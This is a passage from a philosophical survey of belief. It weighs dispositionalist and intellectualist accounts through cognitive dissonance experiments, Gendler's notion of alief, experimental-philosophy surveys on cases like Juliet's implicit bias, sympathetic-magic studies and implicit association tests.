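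*Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) draws some of these laws from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they encounter something that conflicts with what they believe. In 1959, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith gave participants a boring and pointless task that involved repeatedly turning knobs a quarter of the way round. They then offered each participant either $1 or $20 to tell the people waiting outside that the task was really fun. Afterwards, the participants who got $1 rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did.

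The size of the payment was not evidence of whether the task was fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 was a lot of money in 1959 and gave people a good excuse for lying. Those who got $1 seemed to have deceived someone for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people. They removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun, which would mean they had not lied.

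An experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper, which Porot and Mandelbaum describe, makes it less likely that these participants simply inferred the task was fun because nobody would praise a dull one for a dollar. Students took a pill that contained only powdered milk, then wrote essays against allowing controversial speakers on campus, an unpopular view among students at the time. Those who had felt free to refuse were more likely to support a ban afterwards, unless the experimenters had told them the pill would cause stress. Students who expected stress could blame their discomfort on the pill, so they had less reason to change their minds. If the others had only been inferring their views from what they had written, their beliefs about the pill should not have mattered.

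In *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, Porot and Mandelbaum add that people tend to believe what they hear repeatedly. Repetition can lead people to rate even "The Earth is a perfect square" as more true. Porot and Mandelbaum propose that we automatically believe whatever we take in, and that rejecting it takes effort. They also think that a "psychological immune system" protects beliefs central to how we see ourselves. As evidence, they cite a study of 86 countries in which partisanship averaged six percentage points higher just before elections than in quieter periods, even though voters have the most information then. This is weak support, because campaigns also try to stir up loyalty. They accept that several factors probably contribute.

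The evidence from dissonance is better, but it doesn't reveal beliefs with no rationality. The participants who got $1 were sensitive to a conflict among their beliefs, and they resolved it by believing something that would have made their statement honest. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also report an experiment in which participants read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a 3 too briefly to be aware of it. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, whereas flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. People thus seem to draw this valid inference automatically. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum even say that no feature of belief is arguably a better candidate for being constitutive of it than its availability for inferences. Porot and Mandelbaum think that we adjust many, perhaps most, of our beliefs to the evidence. Someone who thinks that the Amazon is the world's longest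 river will readily change their mind if they see evidence that the Nile is longer.

Psychofunctionalists have to assume that beliefs have enough in common to obey the same laws. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel accuses representationalists like them of "reifying a cartoon sketch of the mind". Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2023), in *The Puzzle of Belief*, propose that there are importantly different ways of believing, so a law that held for one might not hold for another. Even if belief is a single kind, it must, according to Porot and Mandelbaum, resemble what we ordinarily call belief. If psychologists discovered a state that never led anyone to draw a sensible conclusion or do a sensible thing, they would have no reason to call it belief, so they could not use it to show that beliefs need no rationality.

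### Must a believer be able to respond to evidence?

Some philosophers accept that people often ignore evidence but insist that a believer must at least be able to respond to it. Helton (2020) argues for this in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*. The first premise is that people ought to revise a belief when they have strong enough evidence against it and nothing undermines that evidence. The second is that they are obliged to revise it only if they can do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. It follows that people can revise any belief they have such evidence against, so a state they could not revise is not a belief.

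Strong feelings do not count as an inability in this sense. You might be too fond of a friend to accept that she stole from you, but you still have the mechanisms needed to change your mind, and you would do so if your affection faded. Helton contrasts this with Sheryl, who learns that the farmers' market is on Fridays and then suffers a brain lesion that makes her unable to revise this one opinion. When the market moves to Sundays, Sheryl sees the flyers, her friends keep telling her, and she even comes across the market on Sundays, but she still turns up at the usual spot every Friday with her bags and shopping list. According to Helton, Sheryl does not believe that the market is on Fridays, and must be in some other state, such as supposing or pretending that it is.

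Helton acknowledges that this is counterintuitive, since Sheryl sincerely says that the market is on Fridays, acts on it and reasons from it. She replies that people can treat a fantasy in all these ways too. In the novel *Uncle Vampire*, Carolyn, a teenager whose uncle molests her, develops a fantasy that he is a vampire. The fantasy pervades her life, but Helton thinks it is probably her way of coping with what she really believes about him. The comparison with Sheryl is not very close, because Carolyn's fantasy seems to depend on a conflicting belief about her uncle, whereas nothing suggests that Sheryl secretly believes the market is on Sundays.

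Helton's first premise is also open to doubt. By parallel reasoning, people ought to form their beliefs on good evidence, so they must be able to. If Mandelbaum's view of belief formation meant that they can't, they would have no beliefs. Helton avoids this conclusion by denying that there is any such obligation, because she thinks a theory must be wrong if it implies that people have few or no beliefs. She keeps the obligation to revise because experiments suggest that people can revise a very wide range of opinions. But if what people can do may count against a supposed obligation, we might also make an exception for Sheryl and say that she has a false belief and is not to blame for keeping it.

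Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, also rejects Helton's first premise, because animals have beliefs but it makes no sense to tell them what they ought to believe. We often need to know whether evidence could change someone's mind, and Flores argues that we call an attitude a belief partly to mark that evidence could change it. Every believer must therefore have a capacity to respond to evidence, which Flores finds even in people with delusions. This capacity doesn't require language or reflection. Bees seem to update their mental maps when other bees dance to show them where pollen is. Caterpillars climb trees by following the light, and if someone puts a lamp at the bottom, they climb down and starve. On Flores's account, the bees' maps can count as beliefs, but no belief guides the caterpillars' climbing.

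Flores applies this to the super-Capgras patient, arguing that calling his conviction a belief would falsely suggest that we could reason with him about it. That is a good reason to explain his condition when we mention his belief, but it doesn't show that he has none. Flores models the argument on Edward Craig's proposal that the concept of knowledge serves to pick out good informants, but a spy who would never reveal a secret is a poor informant and still knows the secret. Flores is open to the weaker conclusion that responding to evidence is part of what makes something a typical belief but isn't required of every belief. On that view, Sheryl could believe that the market is on Fridays.

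Even the stronger conclusion would give Davidson only part of what he wanted. A person might be able to revise each of their beliefs and still have a largely incoherent set, because something always stopped them from doing so.

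## Should people be taken at their word about what they believe?

Juliet makes sense most of the time, so nobody would deny that she has beliefs, but that does not tell us whether she believes that the races are equally intelligent. The simplest answer is that she does, because she sincerely says so. By the same rule, Kaipeng believes that death is not bad and Ben believes that the bridge is closed, whatever they go on to do. Marley-Payne calls this view "intellectualism" in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. Stich defended a version of it in 1978, holding that people who believe something will generally say so when asked, as long as they are psychologically normal and cooperative and have no reason to deceive us.

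### Why asking usually works

It is much easier to ask a colleague whether she thinks the library is open on Sundays than to work it out by watching where she goes at weekends. She can answer at once, without observing her own behaviour, and we normally accept her answer over anyone else's opinion of what she thinks. Philosophers call this special standing first-person authority.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans explained how people can say what they believe. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things as if they had asked whether there will be one. You think about armies and alliances rather than searching your mind for a belief. Philosophers say that the question about your belief is "transparent" to the question about the world. Richard Moran added that someone who answers in this way is making up their mind, whereas an observer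 could only report what that person believes. This helps explain why we hold people to what they say they believe.

It would be very odd for the colleague to say, "The library is open on Sundays, but I don't believe it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that such a statement is absurd but not contradictory. The library could be open without her believing it, and anyone else could say that about her without sounding odd. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so she takes back in the second half of her sentence what she conveyed in the first. Listeners seem to understand assertion this way too. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, note that we can challenge an assertion by replying "You don't believe that" as well as "That isn't true."

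Intellectualists can use Moore's observation against anyone who says that Juliet believes the opposite of what she avows. If she did, she should be able to tell us that she believes black people are less intelligent and that this belief is false. As Schwitzgebel remarks, nobody talks like that. But a sentence can be odd to say and still be true, as Moore's own example shows. Juliet's students could say, without sounding odd, that the races are equally intelligent and that Juliet doesn't believe it.

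Transparency also supports intellectualism less than it seems to. When Juliet asks herself whether the races are equally intelligent, she thinks about the research and concludes that they are. She does not consider how she grades essays, because her grading is not evidence about anyone's intelligence. She would therefore reach the same answer by Evans's method however she behaved in class. The method reveals what she now judges, which is a good guide to her standing attitude only if the rest of her mind follows her judgment.

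Asking people what they believe works so well because their judgments usually carry over into how they act. Schwitzgebel imagines hearing that John has replaced Georgia as head of his department. He is immediately ready to take his questions to John, put forms in John's box and look for John in the head's office. Ben's judgment that the bridge is closed and Juliet's judgment about race do not carry over in this way.

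### Why we don't argue with someone who slips

Aaron Zimmerman argued for intellectualism from the way we praise and criticize people for their beliefs. In his example, someone who knows that the rubbish bin has moved absent-mindedly takes the rubbish to where the bin used to be. We would not call this person ignorant or try to persuade them that the bin has moved. Both responses would be reasonable if the person believed that the bin hadn't moved, so Zimmerman concluded that they don't believe this. Similarly, it would be pointless to argue with Ben that the bridge is closed, or to lend Juliet a book on race and intelligence, which she has probably already read.

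Schwitzgebel agrees that arguing would mostly be out of place, but says that other responses fit the opposite belief. Ben may scold himself for stupidly thinking that the bridge was open. A good argument for equality, at the right moment, might interrupt one of Juliet's biased reactions. We can praise her for assessing the research well, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions. We might also complain that "deep down" she doesn't believe in equality at all.

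These replies are more convincing for Juliet than for Ben. A passenger who reminds Ben about the email is not trying to change his mind, and we can only remind people of things they have already taken in. So Zimmerman explains Ben's brief slip well. But Juliet's bias affects her grading, her hiring and what she expects of cashiers, and a student with an unfair mark would not accept that Juliet had merely been absent-minded.

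Schwitzgebel also thinks that intellectualism lets people off too lightly. He sincerely says that his family matters more than his work, but he leaves early, comes home late and thinks about philosophy on holiday. His wife asks whether he really believes this. If his word settled the matter, he could tell himself that he had the right beliefs and feel less need to change. This argument gives a reason to be careful with the word "belief" rather than evidence about what he believes. An intellectualist can also still criticize him for neglecting his family.

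### Belief and alief

Tamar Gendler attributes habits that don't match people's words to "aliefs", her term for automatic, habitual patterns of response. Visitors to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, but an alief makes them tremble. On her account, Juliet likewise has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs, and Ben believes the bridge is closed but follows his old route because of an alief.

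Gendler writes that belief is "subject to immediate revision" when a person's overall evidence changes, whereas alief depends on habit. A visitor would stop saying that the glass was safe as soon as the staff announced that it had cracked, but hearing that it was sound would not stop the trembling. Juliet presumably formed her opinion about race by reading the research and would change it if the research changed, but good essays from black students still surprise her.

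Stich had a related argument about inference. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule of grammar holds, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. Her brain may follow that rule whenever she understands a sentence, but she still can't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because she can't say whether the rule holds. If she could say that it did, she would easily draw the conclusion. Stich inferred that the states we can put into words form a network in which almost any belief can combine with any other, and that her brain's grasp of the rule lies outside it. Neil Levy has since argued that biases like Juliet's are not beliefs because they take part in reasoning only patchily.

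These arguments give intellectualists a reason to take people at their word about what they believe, even when their words are a poor guide to what they will do. If evidence and reasoning change what Juliet says but not what she does out of habit, her words express the part of her mind that works as belief should.

### What people say about Don, Juliet and Tim

Intellectualists might also appeal to how people ordinarily talk about belief. In Rose and colleagues' survey in 22 countries, most participants said that Don believed his wife was an impostor, even when he went on living with her as before. The exceptions were Iran, where participants were about evenly divided, and the Chinese city of Guangzhou, where the majority was too small to rule out chance.

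Earlier American experiments suggest that people are more willing to say Don believes his wife is an impostor if he says so often. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, tested this on 202 people. In one version he calls his wife an impostor once, and in the other he does so every day. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about Don from −3 to 3. Average agreement that he believed she was an impostor was −0.76 if he had said it once and 1.54 if he said it daily. Average agreement that he believed she was his wife fell from 0.88 to −0.35, although he went on living with her as before in both versions. Another 137 people had to choose between two descriptions of Don's attitude, and 63% of those offered "actually believes" or "just imagines" chose belief. More than a third therefore chose "just imagines", although the paper describes such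 delusions as stereotypical beliefs.

In a final experiment, 120 people read about Don, an office worker who tells his boss that the boss is a foreign spy. When Don had a psychiatric disorder, agreement that he believed this was 3.53 out of 7 if he said it once and 5.43 if he said it every day. When he was only a keen reader of mystery novels, it rose from 3.37 to 4.27, just above the midpoint. Repetition made participants more willing to say Don believed his claim even when he had no disorder, but they did not simply take the mystery fan at his word.

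People trusted Juliet's word much less. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2010) gives her a prejudice against student athletes instead. She openly affirms that athletes are as capable as other students, and both a departmental study and her own records confirm it. But she explains the basics of the course to two soccer players as if they were beginners, and is surprised when one of them writes the best essay. People on a university campus in Wisconsin read this story and others. For each story, 30 people said whether the character believed a certain claim, and another 30 said whether the character knew it.

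| Character and claim | Words | Conduct or feelings | Said "believes" | Said "knows" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet: athletes are as capable as other students | Affirms it | Treats athletes as less intelligent | 23% | 63% |
| Ben: the bridge is closed | Says he must take another route | Drives towards the bridge | 50% | 67% |
| Jamie: only water will come out of the tap | Calls a film about aliens in taps unrealistic | Shouts when a friend turns on a tap | 30% | 83% |
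| Tim: his wife is having an affair | Insists that she would never cheat | Grows anxious when she is late | 67% | 87% |

Tim's story is especially awkward for intellectualists. He has overheard his wife telling another man that she loves him, and he dismisses a friend's warning as jealousy. Two thirds of the participants said he believed she was having an affair, although he denied it to himself and others. However, Tim's avowal may not seem entirely wholehearted, since he insists "a little too vehemently".

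Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, suspected that some participants took "believe" to mean what a character was consciously thinking at that moment. They therefore asked whether Jamie still believed that only water would come out, in the sense that she held the information in her mind even if she could not access it, and 32 out of 40 people said yes. Because that wording nearly gives away the answer, they also tried a subtler change, adding a friend who had fallen asleep during the film and asking about the friend's belief before Jamie's. Of the 37 people who read this version, 22 said that Jamie had the belief. How people understood the question therefore explains much of why so few said that she had it in the original experiment.

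Rose and Schaffer did not think that this would explain the answers about Juliet, whose conflict is lasting. They suspected that disapproval of her had influenced people's answers. To test this, they compared her with an absent-minded professor who thinks on reflection that it is Saturday but behaves as if it were Wednesday. Only 8 of 42 people ascribed the avowed belief to Juliet, while 17 of 43 said the professor believed it was Saturday. So disapproval may have affected the answers about Juliet, but even without it, most people did not ascribe the considered belief to the professor. Rose and Schaffer call such cases "unclear in all directions".

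Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, proposed that belief requires a kind of mental assent that knowledge does not. In one of their cases, Karen accepts her parents' teaching that the earth is at the centre of the universe, but marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true in a physics exam. Buckwalter and colleagues report that 46% of participants said Karen knew that the earth revolves around the sun but did not believe it, and 28% said the same of Cassie, a border collie who barks four times when asked what two plus two is. An intellectualist can welcome the result for Karen, because her exam answer was not a sincere avowal.

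Buckwalter and colleagues then tested how an avowal would affect people's answers, using three versions of the experiment with 329 people in all. Only 11% of those who read the original story said that Karen believed the earth went round the sun. When she also told her friends that she could not deny the evidence for it, 61% did. Buckwalter and colleagues conclude that we often use "belief" for something "thick", which involves endorsement or emotion as well as storing a claim as true. For the original story, 66% agreed that Karen thought the earth went round the sun "at least on some level", which Buckwalter and colleagues take to be a question about "thin" belief. But Karen's remark to her friends also suggests that she has changed her mind since the exam, and the figure may have risen to 61% only because participants noticed this.

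The difference between Don and Juliet may depend on their reasons for saying what they say. Don seems to have little reason to keep calling his wife an impostor unless he believes it. A professor has good reason to say that athletes are as capable as other students whether or not she believes it, so her words are weaker evidence of her belief. None of these experiments tested that explanation, but they show that people don't follow a general rule of putting sincere words before conduct. Rose and colleagues list implicit racism among the cases in which their own rule still needed testing.

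### Do avowals follow the evidence better than habits?

If ordinary usage is divided, intellectualists have to rely on Gendler's claim that beliefs respond to evidence in a way that habits don't. Schwitzgebel thinks she exaggerates the difference, because habits can also respond to evidence. When he starts using a new car park, he soon heads the right way as he leaves the office, sometimes from the first day and without thinking about it. Ben, too, turns round when he sees the bridge.

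Biases can also change. Marley-Payne cites a study by Nilanjana Dasgupta and Anthony Greenwald in which people showed less racial bias after seeing admired black people and disliked white people. In another study, by Natalie Shook and Russell Fazio, white students who shared a room with a black student became less biased over time. Gendler could say that this contact retrained a habit without giving anyone a reason. But getting to know a black roommate is also a good way to get evidence against a stereotype, so the studies fit both explanations. Frankish, in *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, points to evidence that arguments can change people's biased responses in tests, which would be harder to explain as retraining.

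Avowals can be very resistant to evidence. Marley-Payne imagines Sam, a teenager who says that he can get a good job without working hard. He would stop saying it if his friends told him that the job market had changed, but he ignores his family when they tell him the same thing. Marley-Payne also imagines Rich, who defends eating meat. Descriptions of cruelty in slaughterhouses don't change what he says, though a visit to one would. Schwitzgebel suspects that Juliet's avowal is also resistant to evidence. It is part of her liberal politics, and he thinks many liberals would be slow to give up such an opinion if good evidence against it appeared.

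So Gendler needs a test that avowals pass but habits fail. Many sincere avowals fail if a belief must respond to every kind of evidence, or respond immediately, but many habits pass if it need only respond to some evidence eventually. She could reply that she was describing how beliefs ought to respond. Sam is at fault for ignoring his family, whereas nobody is at fault for trembling on a glass walkway. But we also think Juliet ought to stop being surprised when black students write good essays, because she has seen plenty of them. If beliefs are the states that ought to follow the evidence, her low expectations of these students look like beliefs.

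Stich's argument about inference has a similar weakness. The rule of grammar is isolated from the linguist's other thoughts, but other states that people can't put into words are not. In a rally Marley-Payne describes from the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line to keep Rafael Nadal on one side, then two hard shots to the other, which forced a weak return he could put away. He was relying on what he knew about Nadal's speed, but had no time to work out the tactic consciously. Ben's mistaken expectation also combines with his other attitudes. If he wanted a bagel on the way to the bridge, he would work out a detour from the old route.

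We sometimes fail to combine things that we can put into words. For example, you may be unable to think of a four-letter English word that ends in "eny", even though you could easily spell "deny".

### Can people tell why they judge as they do?

We assume that Juliet's avowal rests on research partly because she says it does. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published evidence that people are often wrong about what produced their judgments. They asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their judgments by relying on theories about what would be a sensible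 reason, rather than by observing what went on in their minds.

Shoppers who said that the right-hand pair was the best presumably did think so, and were mistaken only about why they thought it. The experiment therefore leaves much of first-person authority intact, but it weakens Gendler's case, because Juliet could likewise sincerely credit the research for an opinion that she owes mainly to her friends and her politics.

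Thinking about reasons can even make judgments worse. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked basketball experts to predict the result of a game, and those who had to analyse their reasons first were less accurate. Wilson and other colleagues found the same when people predicted how long their romantic relationships would last. Careful reasoning is better for other subjects, such as advanced science, so we should not always trust snap judgments. But the deliberate judgments that intellectualists favour do not always follow the evidence best.

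Frankish thinks that people can also be wrong about which beliefs they have. He imagines Jo, who sincerely says that black people are no less trustworthy than white people, but treats them as if they were less trustworthy. In his view, what we call a conscious thought may be only a sentence we hear in our heads. We would then have to infer our beliefs from these sentences and from what we do, quickly and with some risk of error. If Jo attends to what she says and overlooks how she behaves, she will credit herself with a belief she doesn't have and be sincerely offended if anyone questions it.

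Frankish says only that there is a good chance this is right, and he does not think it makes Jo's words worthless. By telling herself that black people are just as trustworthy, she commits herself to upholding that claim, and she may want to keep her commitments. Suppose she has to choose between two highly recommended builders, Peter, who is white, and Paul, who is black. Her bias makes her prefer Peter. If she wants to keep her commitment more than she wants to hire the man she thinks more trustworthy, she will toss a coin instead.

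Frankish predicts that people like Jo will show less bias when reminded why they made the commitment and that consistency matters, and more bias when encouraged to trust their gut feelings. He reports no experiment that tests this. An intellectualist would expect the same results, since on that view the reminders would also bring to mind what Jo already believes.

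## When do actions and emotions count against what a person says?

Suppose Jo never tosses the coin and always hires Peter. Many people would say her choices show what she really thinks of Paul, whatever she tells herself. The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, who wrote *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing*, developed a theory of belief that supports this judgment. According to Richard (2013), she holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would be appropriate if it were true, given one's situation and desires.

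A theory of this kind can credit people with beliefs they can't put into words. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* gives the example of Bob, a baseball fielder. When the batter hits the ball, Bob can't say where it will come down, but he runs to the right place and catches it. If people believed only what they could say, Bob would have no belief about where the ball was going while he ran to meet it. Marley-Payne would count any state that guides action as a belief, provided it is more sophisticated than a reflex. His reason is that we ascribe beliefs largely to predict and influence what people do, and knowing about states like Bob's helps us do both.

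Juliet's students and colleagues also mostly need to know what she will do. Schwitzgebel admits that if he had to choose, he would ascribe the racist belief to her, because it fits more of her daily behaviour and she seldom stops to reflect.

### Beliefs that their owners think false

The philosopher David Hunter goes further and holds that people can believe the opposite of what they avow. He calls a belief "alienated" if the person who has it judges it false or unjustified. The idea comes from Harry Frankfurt's work on desire. A smoker can wish she didn't want a cigarette and still want one. In the same way, Juliet could believe that black people are less intelligent while judging that belief false.

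But a smoker who disapproves of her craving may crave a cigarette just as much, whereas someone who judges a claim false has already stopped treating it as true in one important way. Hunter defines believing something as being disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. Schwitzgebel points out that these goals normally include accepting truths and avoiding falsehoods. If black people were less intelligent, Juliet would fail to achieve those goals every time she argued that they were not. So by Hunter's own definition, her arguments count against the belief he would ascribe to her.

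Any action-based theory faces this problem, because speaking and reasoning are actions too. *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013) applies Marcus's view to psychiatric patients and calls their utterances "verbal actions". A follower of Marcus cannot discount Juliet's arguments just because they are verbal.

Juliet's egalitarian views can affect her actions as well as her words. In a commentary on *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Frankish suggests that she might campaign for a policy of fair grading and willingly follow it herself. Her bias might also show in what she says, for example if she remarks that a certain student isn't very bright. Frankish thinks the main difference between the two attitudes is that the egalitarian one guides her when she consciously recalls it, while the biased one guides her by default.

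Telling a seminar that the races are equal is easy, so we might give more weight to actions that take effort. Juliet's may still support what she says, since she may also spend evenings campaigning. Even Ben's driving gives no clear answer. Schwitzgebel imagines that, as Ben sets off, he would take the new route if the car in front turned that way, but would head for the bridge if it went straight on. Marcus and Hunter tell us to look at how he is disposed to act, but not how to weigh these dispositions against each other.

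### When a missing reaction does not count

We need to know why a person did something before we can weigh the action against a belief. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge. We would expect Joe to go to the fridge when he wants a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest and be surprised if he found none there. But Joe may keep quiet about the beer because he is stingy, because he has blacked out, or because a bomb in the room will explode if he speaks. His silence in these cases is not evidence that he lacks the belief.

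Suppose a guest asks for a beer and Joe says he has none. He understood the question, he isn't lying and nothing is stopping him from answering truthfully. We would conclude that he doesn't realize there is beer in the fridge, and expect him to go without when he is thirsty or buy more on the way home. But if Joe is merely stingy, he will instead go straight to the fridge once the guest has left, and he may be thinking about the beer even while refusing. An excuse works if it confines the odd behaviour to particular circumstances and leaves the rest of the pattern in place.

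Some excuses only partly succeed. If Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't know that Budweiser is a beer, it is hard to say whether he believes there is beer in it. Distraction and poor reasoning can also leave us unsure about what someone believes.

Without limits on excuses, we could say that Joe believes there is a tiger in his fridge, but is too brave to run away, too polite to mention it and too preoccupied to be surprised when he finds only beer. Schwitzgebel doubts that any explicit rule could separate good excuses from bad ones. A rule that allowed an excuse whenever the general pattern survived would only restate what an excuse is. He compares the problem to listing the exceptions to the generalization that traffic in Los Angeles slows down at about five o'clock on weekdays. We easily recognize exceptions such as holidays and freak snowstorms, although nobody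 could list them all. In practice, we consider how many situations the exception covers and how much those situations matter.

Distraction is a good excuse for Ben on the first morning, but it is much less convincing by the second, when he has overlooked the closure most of the times it mattered. Nothing prevents Juliet from grading fairly, and grading and hiring are where her views about intelligence matter most to other people. Someone choosing a speaker for a debate might care more about other situations. Schwitzgebel accepts that the right answer can depend on what the person ascribing the belief needs to know.

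He also suggests that a missing feeling is harder to excuse than a missing action. We can easily imagine Joe keeping quiet about the beer, but it is hard to see how he could fully believe it was there and feel no surprise at finding the fridge empty. Unwanted feelings raise the opposite problem, because people often feel things that don't fit what they believe.

### Fear on a safe floor, and sugar with a poison label

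Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, notes that the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon is a new version of an old puzzle. David Hume described a man who trembles in an iron cage hanging from a high tower, although he knows the cage will hold him.

Paul Rozin, Linda Millman and Carol Nemeroff produced milder conflicts in the laboratory. In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (1986), they report that people rejected good fudge shaped like dog faeces, and no longer wanted a drink after a dead, sterilized cockroach had briefly touched it. Nemeroff and Rozin describe more of these experiments in a chapter of *Imagining the Impossible* (Rosengren, Johnson and Harris, 2000). Many participants were much less willing to hold rubber "vomit" in their mouths than a clean rubber sink stopper. They also threw darts less accurately at a photograph of John F. Kennedy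 than at one of Hitler.

Wright's *The effect of total bullshit* reproduces the sugar part of the 1986 paper. The experimenter showed each of 50 people two new bottles of white powder and told them that both contained sugar. One label said "Sucrose (Table sugar)". The other said "Sodium Cyanide", with a red "Poison" sticker, and the experimenter explained that the bottle had never been near any cyanide. The experimenter then stirred powder from each bottle into a separate cup of water, and participants marked on a 200-millimetre line how much they would like to drink from each cup. On average, they rated the water with powder from the cyanide-labelled bottle 30.58 points lower, and 41 of the 50 preferred the other cup. Only one of them suggested there might really be cyanide in the bottle.

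This preference would not have been irrational if participants had even a one-in-a-million suspicion of a mix-up, since they lost nothing by choosing the other cup. The experimenters therefore ran a second version with 38 of the participants, pouring sugar from a shop-bought box into both bottles and letting participants put on the labels themselves. The gap fell to 16.5 points, though the two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the experimenters had left out 12 people on the basis of their first results and, by mistake, the new cyanide label had no red sticker. Suspicion of a mix-up is less likely to explain reactions to the fudge, since people can find it disgusting without suspecting that it is anything but fudge.

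Rozin, Grant and colleagues (2007), in *Head versus heart*, tested whether people would pay to act on such feelings. They asked people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia to imagine spending three hours alone in their room in a sweater that a convicted murderer had worn for a day and that had since been washed. Some people rated how unpleasant this would be, and only 17% of them thought it no worse than wearing a new sweater. Others were asked how much they would pay to avoid wearing it, and 66% of them said they would pay nothing. The payments were imaginary, so we don't know what these people would have done with real money. Still, if most of them had believed the sweater could harm them, more should have been willing to pay. The minority who would pay may not have believed it either, since people also pay to avoid unpleasant feelings.

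### What Kaipeng's fear might be

Some philosophers think that fear includes the belief that one is in danger. On this view, the visitor to the glass walkway believes that the floor is unsafe, perhaps while also believing that it is safe. Likewise, Kaipeng believes that death is bad, at least while he trembles, and his fear is direct evidence against what he says. The theory explains why we can call a fear mistaken. But someone who thought that the floor might give way would not normally walk out onto it for pleasure. Participants in the sugar experiment also acknowledged that both bottles contained only sugar.

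Other philosophers compare such fears to perceptual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you have measured them, but you don't believe they are. Similarly, the floor may seem dangerous to a visitor who doesn't believe it is, and death may seem bad to Kaipeng although he believes it isn't. If so, his trembling doesn't count against what he says he believes.

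This comparison works better for visitors to the walkway than for Kaipeng. Someone who has measured the lines and needs a longer one will not choose the line that looks longer, whereas Kaipeng acts to postpone his death. We also don't criticize anyone for seeing an illusion, but Schwitzgebel notes that Kaipeng's fellow Stoics could scorn him for his attitude to death.

A surviving fear might also be a mere habit or reflex that certain cues set off, as in Gendler's notion of alief. Kaipeng would then need practice rather than better arguments. The ancient Stoics held a similar view of sudden fright. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius tells of a Stoic who turned pale during a storm at sea. The Stoic later explained that even a wise man may turn pale before he has time to think, but that he does not then agree that anything terrible is happening.

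*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* suggests that a frightened visitor might stop trembling after jumping up and down and seeing that the floor held. This change could be either learning or retraining, as with the students whose bias faded after they shared a room with a black student.

Habit explains Kaipeng's trembling well, but not his regret. To regret a friend's death for her sake, he has to think about her and what she has lost, and Schwitzgebel counts Kaipeng's thoughts about how terrible such a death is as judgments. His precautions also take planning, but they may be compatible with his avowal, because the Stoics thought it reasonable to prefer life to death, other things being equal, without thinking death bad. They did not think it reasonable to do something shameful to stay alive. If Kaipeng would abandon a comrade to save himself, that would be much stronger evidence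 against his avowal than any amount of trembling.

### What tests of implicit bias measure

Psychologists look for biases like Juliet's with tasks that give people little chance to control their answers. Neil Levy describes two in *Am I A Racist?* In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), participants sort faces and words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, one key is for black faces and unpleasant words such as "cancer", and the other is for white faces and pleasant words such as "puppy". In another round, the pairings are swapped. Most white Americans are faster when black faces share a key with unpleasant words. In the other task, the affect misattribution procedure, participants glimpse a black or white face for about 75 milliseconds and then rate how attractive a Chinese character is. White Americans typically give lower ratings after a black face, apparently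 because they mistake their reaction to the face for a reaction to the character.

These scores measure how quickly people sort words and how much they like Chinese characters. To learn about their attitudes in daily life, we need to know how well the scores predict what they do. Levy cites a study in which scores on the affect misattribution procedure helped to predict who would not vote for Barack Obama in 2008, even after the researchers allowed for openly stated prejudice. But Berger acknowledges in *Implicit Attitudes and Awareness* that in recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, such measures predict behaviour rather weakly.

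In 2009 Anthony Greenwald, who developed the IAT, and his colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.24 between scores on race IATs and behaviour towards black people. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues estimated it at about 0.15. A correlation of 0 would mean that the scores did not help to predict behaviour, and 1 would mean that they predicted it perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in people's behaviour that the scores account for, about 6% on the first estimate and 2% on the second.

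Greenwald and others have replied that small effects can add up over thousands of hiring decisions. That may be true, but it doesn't help much in working out what one particular person believes. The tests may be part of the problem, since Levy reports that different measures of implicit attitudes do not agree well with one another. In any case, a score on a sorting task would add very little to what we already know about Juliet's conduct.

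### Are implicit biases beliefs?

Many psychologists think the tests detect associations, which are much simpler than beliefs. In Levy's example, most of us associate salt with pepper, but no conclusion follows from this, even for someone who wants pepper. If Juliet merely associated black people with low intelligence, she would not thereby believe anything about them.

Eric Mandelbaum argues that implicit attitudes are beliefs, because people draw inferences from them. In one experiment, participants were willing to pay more for a sweater if a celebrity had worn it, but that amount fell if the sweater had since been washed. They seem to have reasoned, without noticing it, that washing removed whatever the celebrity had left behind. If they were only adding up pleasant associations, washing should have raised the price, since people like clean laundry. In other experiments, participants came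 to like a group after hearing that it was disliked by another group that they implicitly disliked. One might reason this way about the enemy of an enemy. The result is hard to explain by association, since everything participants heard about the group they came to like was negative.

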